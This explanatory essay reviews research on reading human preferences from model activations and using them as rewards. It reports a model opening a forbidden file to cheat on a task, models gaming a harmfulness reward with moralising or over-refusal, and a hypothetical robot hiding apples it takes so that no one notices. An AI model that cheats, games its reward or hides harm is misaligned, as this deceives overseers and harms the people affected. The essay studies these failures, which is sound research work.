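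An explicit reward model can do better. After a training step on a preferred reply with hidden state $h^+$ and a rejected one with $h^-$, the reward of another reply with hidden state $h$ changes in proportion to

$$h \cdot (h^+ - h^-)$$

If the network represents "sure" and "yes" similarly, an increase in the reward of "yes" also increases the reward of "sure". The explicit model can therefore use what the network learned about meaning during pretraining.

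With longer replies, implicit reward models can do worse than chance, because raising the probability of one wording can lower the reward of another with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on four replies that agree with a statement and four that disagree. Both kinds ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time.

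They also used larger datasets and six language models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | more of the same | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | paraphrased or translated replies | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | more of the same | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | a different maths collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
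| Maths | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Hidden states did better than output probabilities when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When a chat-trained model judged maths and code, output probabilities did better by almost ten points, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. Similarly, in the orchard, a reader of activations might work well with a new camera angle but badly with a new kind of task.

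Implicit reward models don't need to be able to write an answer in order to judge it. This is evidence against another explanation for their weakness, that they have to learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested the explanation with a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Implicit models recognised correct routes in 99.3% of test cases, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, but couldn't produce a single correct route.

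Razin and colleagues trained the whole network in their experiments and held the hidden states fixed only in their theoretical analysis, so these reward models aren't strictly probes. The results support reading preferences from hidden states, but they don't show that a frozen network already contains those preferences in readable form.

### A reward function in next-token prediction

Implicit reward models still have to be trained on human comparisons. In *Generalist Reward Models* (2025), Li and colleagues claimed that a capable enough language model already encodes a reward function, which can be extracted without any preference labels. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues had also extracted rewards from text in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by treating writing as behaviour with a goal.

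The reasoning starts from an assumption about how writers choose their words. Suppose a writer's continuation *y* of a text *x* leads to a total future reward *Q*, and she picks better continuations exponentially more often:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{Q(x,y)/\alpha}$$

The constant α says how random she is. If a language model has learned these probabilities correctly, we can run the formula backwards. For two continuations of the same text,

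$$Q(x,y_1) - Q(x,y_2) = \alpha \ln \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}$$

If 70% of writers choose the first and 30% the second, and α is 1, the first is worth 0.85 more.

The formula assumes that people are nearly optimal apart from random slips, an assumption Skalse and Abate examined. It therefore equates what people usually write with what they want. On a forum for quick-tempered gardeners, "so I took the apples back" may be a much more common continuation than "so I let it go". The extracted reward would then favour taking the apples back, even if most of the gardeners regret it afterwards. The formula also treats the whole internet as one writer with one goal, though a model's probabilities combine the writing of people who want different things. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, however well the model predicts what people write.

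The method also has a practical problem. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version in which the reward for each token is the logarithm of the probability a fixed model gives it. Suppose three possible next words have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Their rewards are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. Choosing among all three in those proportions gives an average reward of −1.03, while always choosing the first gives −0.69. The best strategy at each step is therefore to choose the most likely word, which makes the text repetitive and formulaic. Wang and colleagues call this triviality bias.

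Their remedy uses two versions of the model, a generalist with probability $p_b$ for a token and a specialist with probability $p_s$, which is the same model after fine-tuning on good writing. The reward becomes

$$\ln p_s + k\,(1-p_s)^{\lambda} \ln \frac{p_s}{p_b}$$

The added term favours tokens that the specialist uses more than the generalist, and it shrinks towards zero for tokens that were already almost certain. The constants *k* and λ set its size and how fast it shrinks.

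The simple reward was still useful. It raised the score of a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights from 83.1 to 84.5 on a test of long-form writing graded by a language model, and the corrected reward raised it to 86.3. On literature and the arts, the score rose from 63.1 to 64.6 with the simple reward and to 67.8 with the corrected one. On one test of creative continuation, the simple reward lowered the score from 85.8 to 84.7, while the corrected one raised it to 86.4.

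However, the correction weakens the original claim. Its last factor is the ratio that defines Razin and colleagues' implicit reward, and that ratio depends on the fine-tuning data. Someone had to decide which texts counted as good writing, so part of the preference came from that choice rather than from next-token prediction.

### What the user feels

The closest counterpart to Wichers's angry human is the person typing to a chat model. Freire and colleagues had looked for representations of how pleasant a situation would be for a typical person. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked instead for the emotions of particular speakers in a conversation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's chat models.

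*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the model has separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. While the assistant is writing its reply, the other speaker is the user, so an engineer could look for the user's mood in the other-speaker representation. The directions for the current speaker's emotion also overlap with directions taken from stories about third parties. This suggests that the model applies one general scheme for emotions to whichever character is relevant, rather than having one set of emotions for itself and another for users.

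Adding emotion directions to the activations also changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. This is evidence that the model uses these directions, but not that it uses its estimate of the user's emotion. Testing that would require editing the model's representation of the user's emotion and observing how the assistant's reply changes.

The text baseline is a problem here as well. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried to reproduce the decoding results with averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore word order and involve no language model. Anthropic's researchers had told the writer of their stories not to name the emotion, so that a probe couldn't just detect the word. One story about desperation describes a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest. It never says "desperate", but many of its words often appear near "desperate" in other texts.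 Anthropic hadn't released the stories, so the experimenters ran a similar test on comments. After they removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym, the word averages still scored 0.78–0.81, about one point lower than before. Successful decoding therefore doesn't show that the model represents emotions more richly than a dictionary of word associations does.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) raises a different objection, that these representations don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. This matters for whether the model itself has emotions, but a representation of someone else's anger can be accurate without working like anger.

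A user's emotion also differs from her satisfaction with the assistant, which is what matters for predicting preferences. She can be upset but satisfied with the assistant, or happy but dissatisfied with it.

| What the user writes | Her mood | Satisfied with the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks the assistant for helping with her father's eulogy | sad | yes |
| Jokes about the cake that its recipe ruined | cheerful | no |
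| Rages at her landlord and says the draft letter is perfect | angry | yes |

A probe that detects only mood would get all three wrong, but a baseline that reads the text could get them right, since the answers are in the words. Cases in which a polite user is quietly giving up are therefore harder and more useful. Their labels have to come from the users themselves, because an outside judge sees only the same text as the baseline.

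### The model's own good and bad states

Some representations that look relevant to human preferences are about the model itself. One example is the value neurons described earlier, which track whether the model will answer correctly. Another is valence, or how good or bad a state is. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) asked whether a model's choices depend on the valence of its own internal states.

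Berg and Kaiser first build a valence direction for each model by taking its average activations on passages about contentment, relief and similar states, and subtracting its average activations on passages about distress, dread and the like. The model then "visits" two zones with meaningless names, six times each, and writes a few sentences about every visit. During visits to one of the zones, Berg and Kaiser add the valence direction to the model's activations. They then stop adding it and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

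The model could choose a zone because it had described it in happier words. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all the descriptions without any intervention and added the valence direction only while it processed the finished text. The words were therefore identical in every condition, and only the stored intermediate results that a language model looks up when it produces later tokens differed. In five of seven models, a more positive intervention on a zone's description still made the model more likely to choose that zone, and a more negative one made it less likely. This is a much stricter control than a text baseline because the text can't explain the difference.

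Berg and Kaiser also tested whether one model, OLMo-2-32B, would end a state imposed on it. They gave it a tool that removed the intervention, without telling it what the intervention did. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative intervention, compared with 4–5% under positive ones and about 7% under random ones. Berg and Kaiser say that none of this shows whether the model experiences anything.

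A preference of this kind belongs to the model, which could avoid its own negative states without representing what any person wants. But the model's own preferences are not clearly separate from those it attributes to people. In another version of the experiment, a person called Maya visited the zones, and the intervention was applied to the passages about her. This shifted the model's own choice about as much as before, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested. It equally changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. The valence seems to attach to the zone rather than the visitor.

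A probe trained on valence could therefore be measuring the model's state, the user's, a third party's or just how pleasant the topic is. Other directions may be more specific. Berg and Kaiser describe a 2026 study of 25 models in which Tagliabue and colleagues found a pain-related direction that responds to harm directed at the model but not at the user. An engineer who wants to measure the user's satisfaction would need a direction that responds to the user's state but not the model's. To find one, she could use conversations in which the user is pleased but the topic is unpleasant and the outlook is bad for the other characters and the model, along with conversations in which all of these are reversed.

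Berg and Kaiser's work also suggests how to separate what a model learned in pretraining from what its developers taught it later. OLMo-2-32B has public copies from several stages of training. The valence direction was almost the same in the base model as in the later ones, but the base model's choices barely depended on it. That dependence emerged mainly during DPO. Apparently, pretraining had already produced the representation, and preference training connected it to choice. An engineer could use the same copies to study user satisfaction, training a probe for it on each copy with the same conversations and labels and comparing each probe with a separate text reader. If the probe did as well on the base model as on the final one, preference training couldn't be the source of the information it uses.

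## Using the extracted predictor as a reward

The purpose of extracting a preference predictor is to train an agent with it. Wichers suggests doing so in a loop, which he calls iterative bootstrapping:

1. Train an agent on a reward that is easy to write down but imperfect, such as a point for each apple.
2. Use a small number of labelled moments to extract a preference predictor from the agent's activations.
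3. Replace the agent's reward with the predictor's score.
4. Train the same agent further on the new reward.
5. Extract a new predictor from the retrained agent, and repeat.

Wichers didn't run this loop. He writes in his abstract that the predictor "can be used as the reward function of an RL agent", but in his conclusion he leaves that experiment to future work. He relies on the results of Christiano and colleagues, whose predictor took observations as input instead of an agent's activations. The 2021 follow-up team had the same goal as Wichers but stopped after the tie in Doom and reported no attempt to use an extracted predictor as a reward.

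Under step 3, a moment in the apple world counts as satisfactory unless the human is angry or has been scared away by the fence, so an agent that never touches an apple could earn the maximum reward at every step. A designer who still wants apples has to keep some reward for them and decide how many apples are worth a moment of anger.

Later rounds also won't necessarily improve on the first. A retrained agent visits new states and may learn more about people there. But if the first predictor only counts apples, an agent trained on its scores benefits from tracking that count, which will probably make the count even easier for the next predictor to read. Breaking this cycle requires new labels, such as labels for moments when the person is angry even though the robot has taken few apples.

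### Why a good ranking isn't enough

Wichers got an AUC of 0.93 using activations, but AUC ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which affects an agent's choices when the scores are used as rewards. Suppose the robot takes the person's apples to market. The main road always bruises them a little, while a short cut has an even chance of delivering them in perfect condition or ruining them. The robot's choice of route depends on how close the score for slightly bruised apples is to the scores for perfect and ruined ones.

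| Outcome | Her satisfaction | Predictor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ruined apples | 0 | 0 |
| Bruised apples (main road) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Perfect apples | 1 | 1 |
| Short cut, on average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The predictor ranks the three outcomes correctly, so it will pass any test of ranking. But the person prefers the short cut (0.5 against 0.4), and a robot trained on the predictor's scores will take the main road (0.8 against 0.5). The robot would take the short cut only if the short cut's chance of success were above 80%, while she would take it at anything above 40%.

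*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that, in general, error-free comparisons between outcomes reveal only their order, which isn't enough to find the best behaviour in an environment that involves chance. If the person chooses consistently between gambles, however, those choices determine the total reward of every possible episode, apart from the unit and the zero point. In the market example, the engineer could vary the short cut's chance of success until the person had no preference between the two roads. This would happen at 40%, which shows that bruised apples are worth 0.4 to the person.

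Human inconsistency can help here. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who values bruised apples at 0.4 picks them over ruined ones 60% of the time, while a person who values them at 0.8 picks them 69% of the time. A couple of hundred comparisons would usually be enough to tell the two apart. But this works only if people's mistakes become rarer as the gap in value grows, at the rate given by the model.

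A probe trained on Wichers's yes-or-no labels estimates how likely the person is to be satisfied, not how satisfied she is. If she is certain to be mildly content in one state and delighted in another, both should score close to 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the second.

The zero point also matters if the agent can decide when an episode ends. Suppose the robot scores between 0.2 and 0.6 at every step and can go home whenever it likes. It gets the highest total by staying out as long as possible. Subtracting 0.7 from every score doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, but it makes every score negative, so the robot does best to go home at once. Christiano and colleagues shifted their predicted rewards to average zero because their comparisons didn't determine the zero point. They also removed episodes of variable length, but did so because an early ending reveals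 information about the task.

A predictor with a high AUC can still teach the agent almost nothing. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), in which a model learns to write training tasks and a probe supplies the reward, warns that a probe may classify held-out examples well but give nearly the same score to everything the model currently produces. For example, an apple-world probe might separate rage from calm perfectly but score all calm moments between 0.97 and 0.98. Once the agent has learned to avoid rage, those scores give it little guidance about what to improve.

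A reward doesn't have to match the person's satisfaction exactly to be useful. On the simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons, made by a program that knew the true reward, did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward made the task easier to learn by rewarding behaviour that usually leads to success later. A predicted reward is useful if the behaviour that earns the most of it is also behaviour the person likes, and measuring that requires training an agent.

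### Searching for the predictor's mistakes

An agent in training looks for the moments that score highest, and some of them score highly because the predictor is wrong about them.

Suppose the robot can choose among many plans for the day, all of which would leave the person half satisfied, for a true value of 0.5. The predictor's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest score will be about 0.65 if the robot compares ten plans and about 0.82 if it compares a thousand. The increase comes entirely from picking a plan with a larger scoring error, so the person is no happier.

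Christiano and colleagues dealt with this mainly by asking for new comparisons throughout training, so that people could judge the states the agent had started to visit. They asked less often as training went on, with the number of questions per step falling by about half each time the total number of steps doubled. They also trained three predictors on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged the results, which makes one predictor's mistake less likely to decide the reward. They asked people to compare the clips on which the three predictors disagreed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

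Extraction was supposed to save labels, but if the person has to judge new moments in every round, 50 labels may turn into several hundred. Wichers expects a predictor that draws on the agent's wide experience to generalise better, which would reduce the need for new labels. That is plausible for states like those the first agent visited, but a new reward can lead the agent to different states, and his test moments came from agents that were still trying to maximise apples.

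Designers can also penalise the agent for straying too far from its original behaviour, usually by comparing the probabilities that the old and new networks give to each action. This keeps the agent closer to states where the predictor has been tested. It also limits how much the agent can improve, which is a drawback for an agent that needs to change a lot, such as one that started out using an electric fence on people.

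### A frozen copy or a fresh fit

Training on the new reward changes the agent's network, so the probe may no longer fit the network's activations. An image-based predictor doesn't have this problem, since a picture of an angry person stays the same however the agent changes.

One solution is to keep a frozen copy of the original agent that takes no actions. The copy receives the new agent's observations, and the probe reads the copy's activations. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, the probe reads a frozen model in this way so that the reward depends only on the current task. The engineer has to run two networks, and if the agent has memory, the copy needs the full history of observations. The larger drawback is that the copy never learns anything new. If the retrained robot starts working in the person's kitchen, the probe has to rely on a network trained only in the orchard.

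The alternative is to refit the probe as the agent changes. Because the labels are attached to recorded moments, the engineer can run the current network on the old recordings and fit a new probe to its activations without asking the person for more labels. But the old moments will gradually become less typical of what the agent does. Labelling new ones may help little if the retraining is going well, because few of them will be unsatisfactory. If only 2% are, a random sample of 50 will contain one on average.

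Refitting also assumes that the agent still represents the preference. It originally did so because it got fewer apples when people were angry, and the new reward may give it less incentive to. Training on a probe's score can make the probe less reliable, so with either solution the engineer should keep checking the probe against fresh labels.

### Harm that nobody notices

Even with better labels and a stable network, the agent may have learned what people react to rather than what they want. It learns about a person through her reactions, and she reacts only to what she notices.

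| What the robot does | Does she get angry? | Would she mind if she knew? | Score if the predictor reads only anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes three apples in front of her | no | no | high |
| Takes twelve apples in front of her | yes | yes | low |
| Takes twelve apples and hides the gap | no | yes | high |

If the robot also keeps some reward for apples, the third row gives it the most reward. Retraining on this predictor would then teach the robot to hide what it takes, which is worse than what the original robot did. Wichers's labels rule out one version of this, because driving the human away with the fence counts as unsatisfactory even though it prevents the human from taking apples, but they don't cover harm that the human never discovers.

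In response, the engineer can change the labels by showing the person a full recording of the day, including the hidden gap, and asking how she feels about it. A probe trained on her answers may succeed, because the robot has good reason to track both how many apples it has taken and whether she can see the gap. Her answers would then train the probe to use the number of apples taken and ignore whether she can see the gap.

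This won't work for harm that never affected the robot's reward, such as the noise of its motors, because the robot's activations may not represent it. The engineer could give the predictor the observations as well as the activations, but it would then need more labels. She also has to think of the harm herself or show the person recordings that reveal it, which for motor noise means video with sound.

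### Rewarding a language model for accuracy

No published experiment seems to have trained an agent on a preference it had learned by living among people, but several groups have recently used a language model's activations as a source of reward.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete example. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a language model presents as fact. They started with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a chat model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, marked the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. Prasad and colleagues then trained probes on the original Gemma's activations to predict these judgements.

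The method has two stages. In the first, one probe finds each factual claim and another estimates whether it is false. If a claim seems false, the model must keep, withdraw or correct it, and then write a suitable passage. In the second stage, further probes score the withdrawal or correction. The original Gemma reads the text and rates its clarity and relevance, and the reward is the probes' score multiplied by these ratings. During training, the scoring probes run on a frozen copy of the original model.

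After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide this figure into three parts:

- The trained model made fewer false claims to begin with (10 points).
- Inserting withdrawals and corrections into an answer as the model wrote it led to fewer false claims in the rest of the answer (35 points).
- The withdrawals and corrections dealt with existing false claims (13 points).

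The complete system also had the model write 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to help pick the best. Given the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% without this training. Much of the 58% reduction therefore comes from using the probes while the model writes, rather than from training on their scores.

The model showed little sign of having learned to raise its probe scores without becoming more accurate. It made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't just become more cautious. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, it chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes and measured the hallucinations, so a consistent mistake by Gemini would count as a success. Prasad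 and colleagues checked many of its judgements by hand. They acknowledge that longer training might change the outcome.

Two other results are relevant to reading rewards from activations. Prasad and colleagues compared the probes with simply asking Gemma to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. When each method chose among 256 versions, the probes' choices succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often. This isn't an even contest, because the probes had trained on Gemini's labels and the ratings hadn't. The probes also worked about equally well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, so in this case training hadn't changed the network enough to matter. (That test used a single training run.)

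The study resembles Wichers's proposal in that its probes rely on knowledge the model already had. But that knowledge is about facts, and the only human preference involved is a general one for accurate answers. Gemini could also label as many claims as the experimenters would pay for, whereas the person in the orchard is the only source of labels about herself. Gemma's developers may also have trained it to be accurate, in which case its ability to detect its own errors wasn't a by-product of training for some other goal.

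### Giving a reward model access to the agent

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward model both the text of the chat model's replies and the chat model's last-layer activations. An added module picks out relevant information from these activations and combines it with the reward model's own summary of the text. The activations receive more weight as training goes on.

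Huang and colleagues refit the reward model after each training step, updating only the added module and the final scoring layer. They used no new human labels. For each question, they treated the reply that the reward model scored highest as preferred and the one it scored lowest as rejected. They also added a second term to the training objective to widen the gaps between scores, because the replies to a question tend to become more alike as training continues.

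The table shows results with RLOO, one of the two training algorithms tested. The first two columns show how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's replies to a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2, a standard test for chat models. The last column shows a similar kind of win rate for a separate model's summaries of forum posts.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3-8B | Summaries |
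|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, fixed | 26.0% | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Text only, scoring layer refitted | 27.0% | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| Text and activations, no refitting | 20.5% | 27.4% | 50.6% |
| Text and activations, refitted | 31.2% | 38.2% | 81.6% |

Refitting without the activations helped the chat models only slightly, and adding activations without refitting made them worse. In a test with the Llama model, activations added without refitting did about as well as random noise with the same mean and variance. These results show that the benefit came from combining the activations with refitting. They don't show that a good probe loses accuracy over time, because the added module had never learned to use activations.

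The reward model's accuracy on a separate set of preference pairs also improved. It started at 72.3%, fell to 68–69% when Huang and colleagues added the untrained module, and ended at 77.4% for one chat model and 78.6% for the other. This is a surprisingly large gain for a reward model trained on its own judgements. Huang and colleagues attribute it to information in the activations, and replacing the activations with noise did remove the benefit in the chat test.

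This is very different from a preference that an agent learns incidentally. The preferences originally come from a reward model that other developers trained for the purpose. The chat model trains on the reward model's scores throughout, so we would expect the chat model's activations to contain information about what scores well. The study is better evidence that an agent's activations can improve an existing reward than that they can replace one.

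### Penalising cheating and harmful answers

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen reader with one that uses the current agent's activations. In the first relevant experiment, a language model with 9 billion weights had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The instructions gave only a range for the target, but a file that the model wasn't supposed to open contained the exact number. The model earned a reward for a correct answer whether or not it had opened the file.

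With this reward alone, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in all of them within ten updates. Fel and colleagues then subtracted a cheating score, read from activations along a single direction. Cheating almost disappeared, and the share of problems the model solved honestly rose to 96–98%. Using a random direction instead had no such effect. Discarding every attempt in which the model cheated worked in only one of three training runs, so the score did more than flag attempts that a simple rule could have caught.

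They next gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, again with the solutions in a forbidden file. None of the models had trained on chess.

| Training on the number game | Opened the file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 99% | 1% |
| With a cheating score from the model's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| With a cheating score from a frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

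The frozen reader did better than the model's own activations, but freezing may not be the reason. Fel and colleagues describe the reader as a frozen base model, but the model they name in the set-up, Qwen3.6-35B, is different from the model in training and much larger. A larger model may be better at recognising cheating.

Fel and colleagues' second experiment provides a cleaner comparison because here the frozen reader was a copy of the model being trained. They aimed to reduce harmful answers, and this time the score from the activations was the whole reward, apart from a penalty for straying from a reference model. The direction was the average activation on harmful answers minus the average on safe ones. They compared computing it once on the frozen copy with recomputing it on the current model after every update. They also tested an earlier method by Libon and colleagues that trains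 the model against a continually refitted probe.

The table shows the average harmfulness of answers to harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of harmless questions that the model answered. Neither set was used in choosing the final models.

| Method | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: harmless questions answered | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
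| Original model | 0.73 | 91% | 0.72 | 89% |
| Libon and colleagues' probe | 0.21 | 91% | 0.30 | 86% |
| Direction from the current model | 0.01 | 72% | 0.02 | 73% |
| Direction from the frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.03 | 81% |

Both directions reduced harm much more than the earlier method, but they also led to more refusals of harmless questions. The difference between the frozen copy and the current model is tiny for harmfulness and has opposite signs for refusals. With one training run per setting, this is a tie. The evidence for frozen readers therefore comes mostly from chess, where reader size is a confounding factor.

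With longer training on the frozen copy's score, the models began to exploit this reward by writing long moralising passages or repeating their refusals. Such answers score well because they contain nothing harmful, just as an apple-world agent could score well by never picking an apple.

Harmfulness is closer to a human preference than factual accuracy is, since it depends on what people object to. But Fel and colleagues chose the behaviours in advance and had labelled examples of them. They also used finished chat models, which usually get explicit training on what counts as harmful. (The Llama model was a version with its tendency to refuse removed.) Neither experiment involved learning what a particular person wants from interacting with them.

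### Running the missing experiment

Wichers's loop would be easy to test in the apple world, because the program tracks whether the human is satisfied at every step. An experimenter could retrain copies of the same agent, each on one of four rewards: the true label, a probe on a frozen copy, a probe refitted as the agent changes, and an image-based predictor trained on the same labels as the probes. Each copy would also get the same small reward for apples, so that doing nothing isn't the best strategy.

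She would then plot predicted and true satisfaction during training. If the predicted value keeps rising while the true one levels off or falls, the agent is exploiting the predictor's errors. To test for unnoticed harm, she could add a shed where the agent can hide apples, and have the program record the human as unsatisfied about missing apples even when the human hasn't noticed they are gone. An agent trained on the extracted predictor should not hide apples in the shed. If it does, the predictor was tracking the human's reactions rather than its satisfaction.
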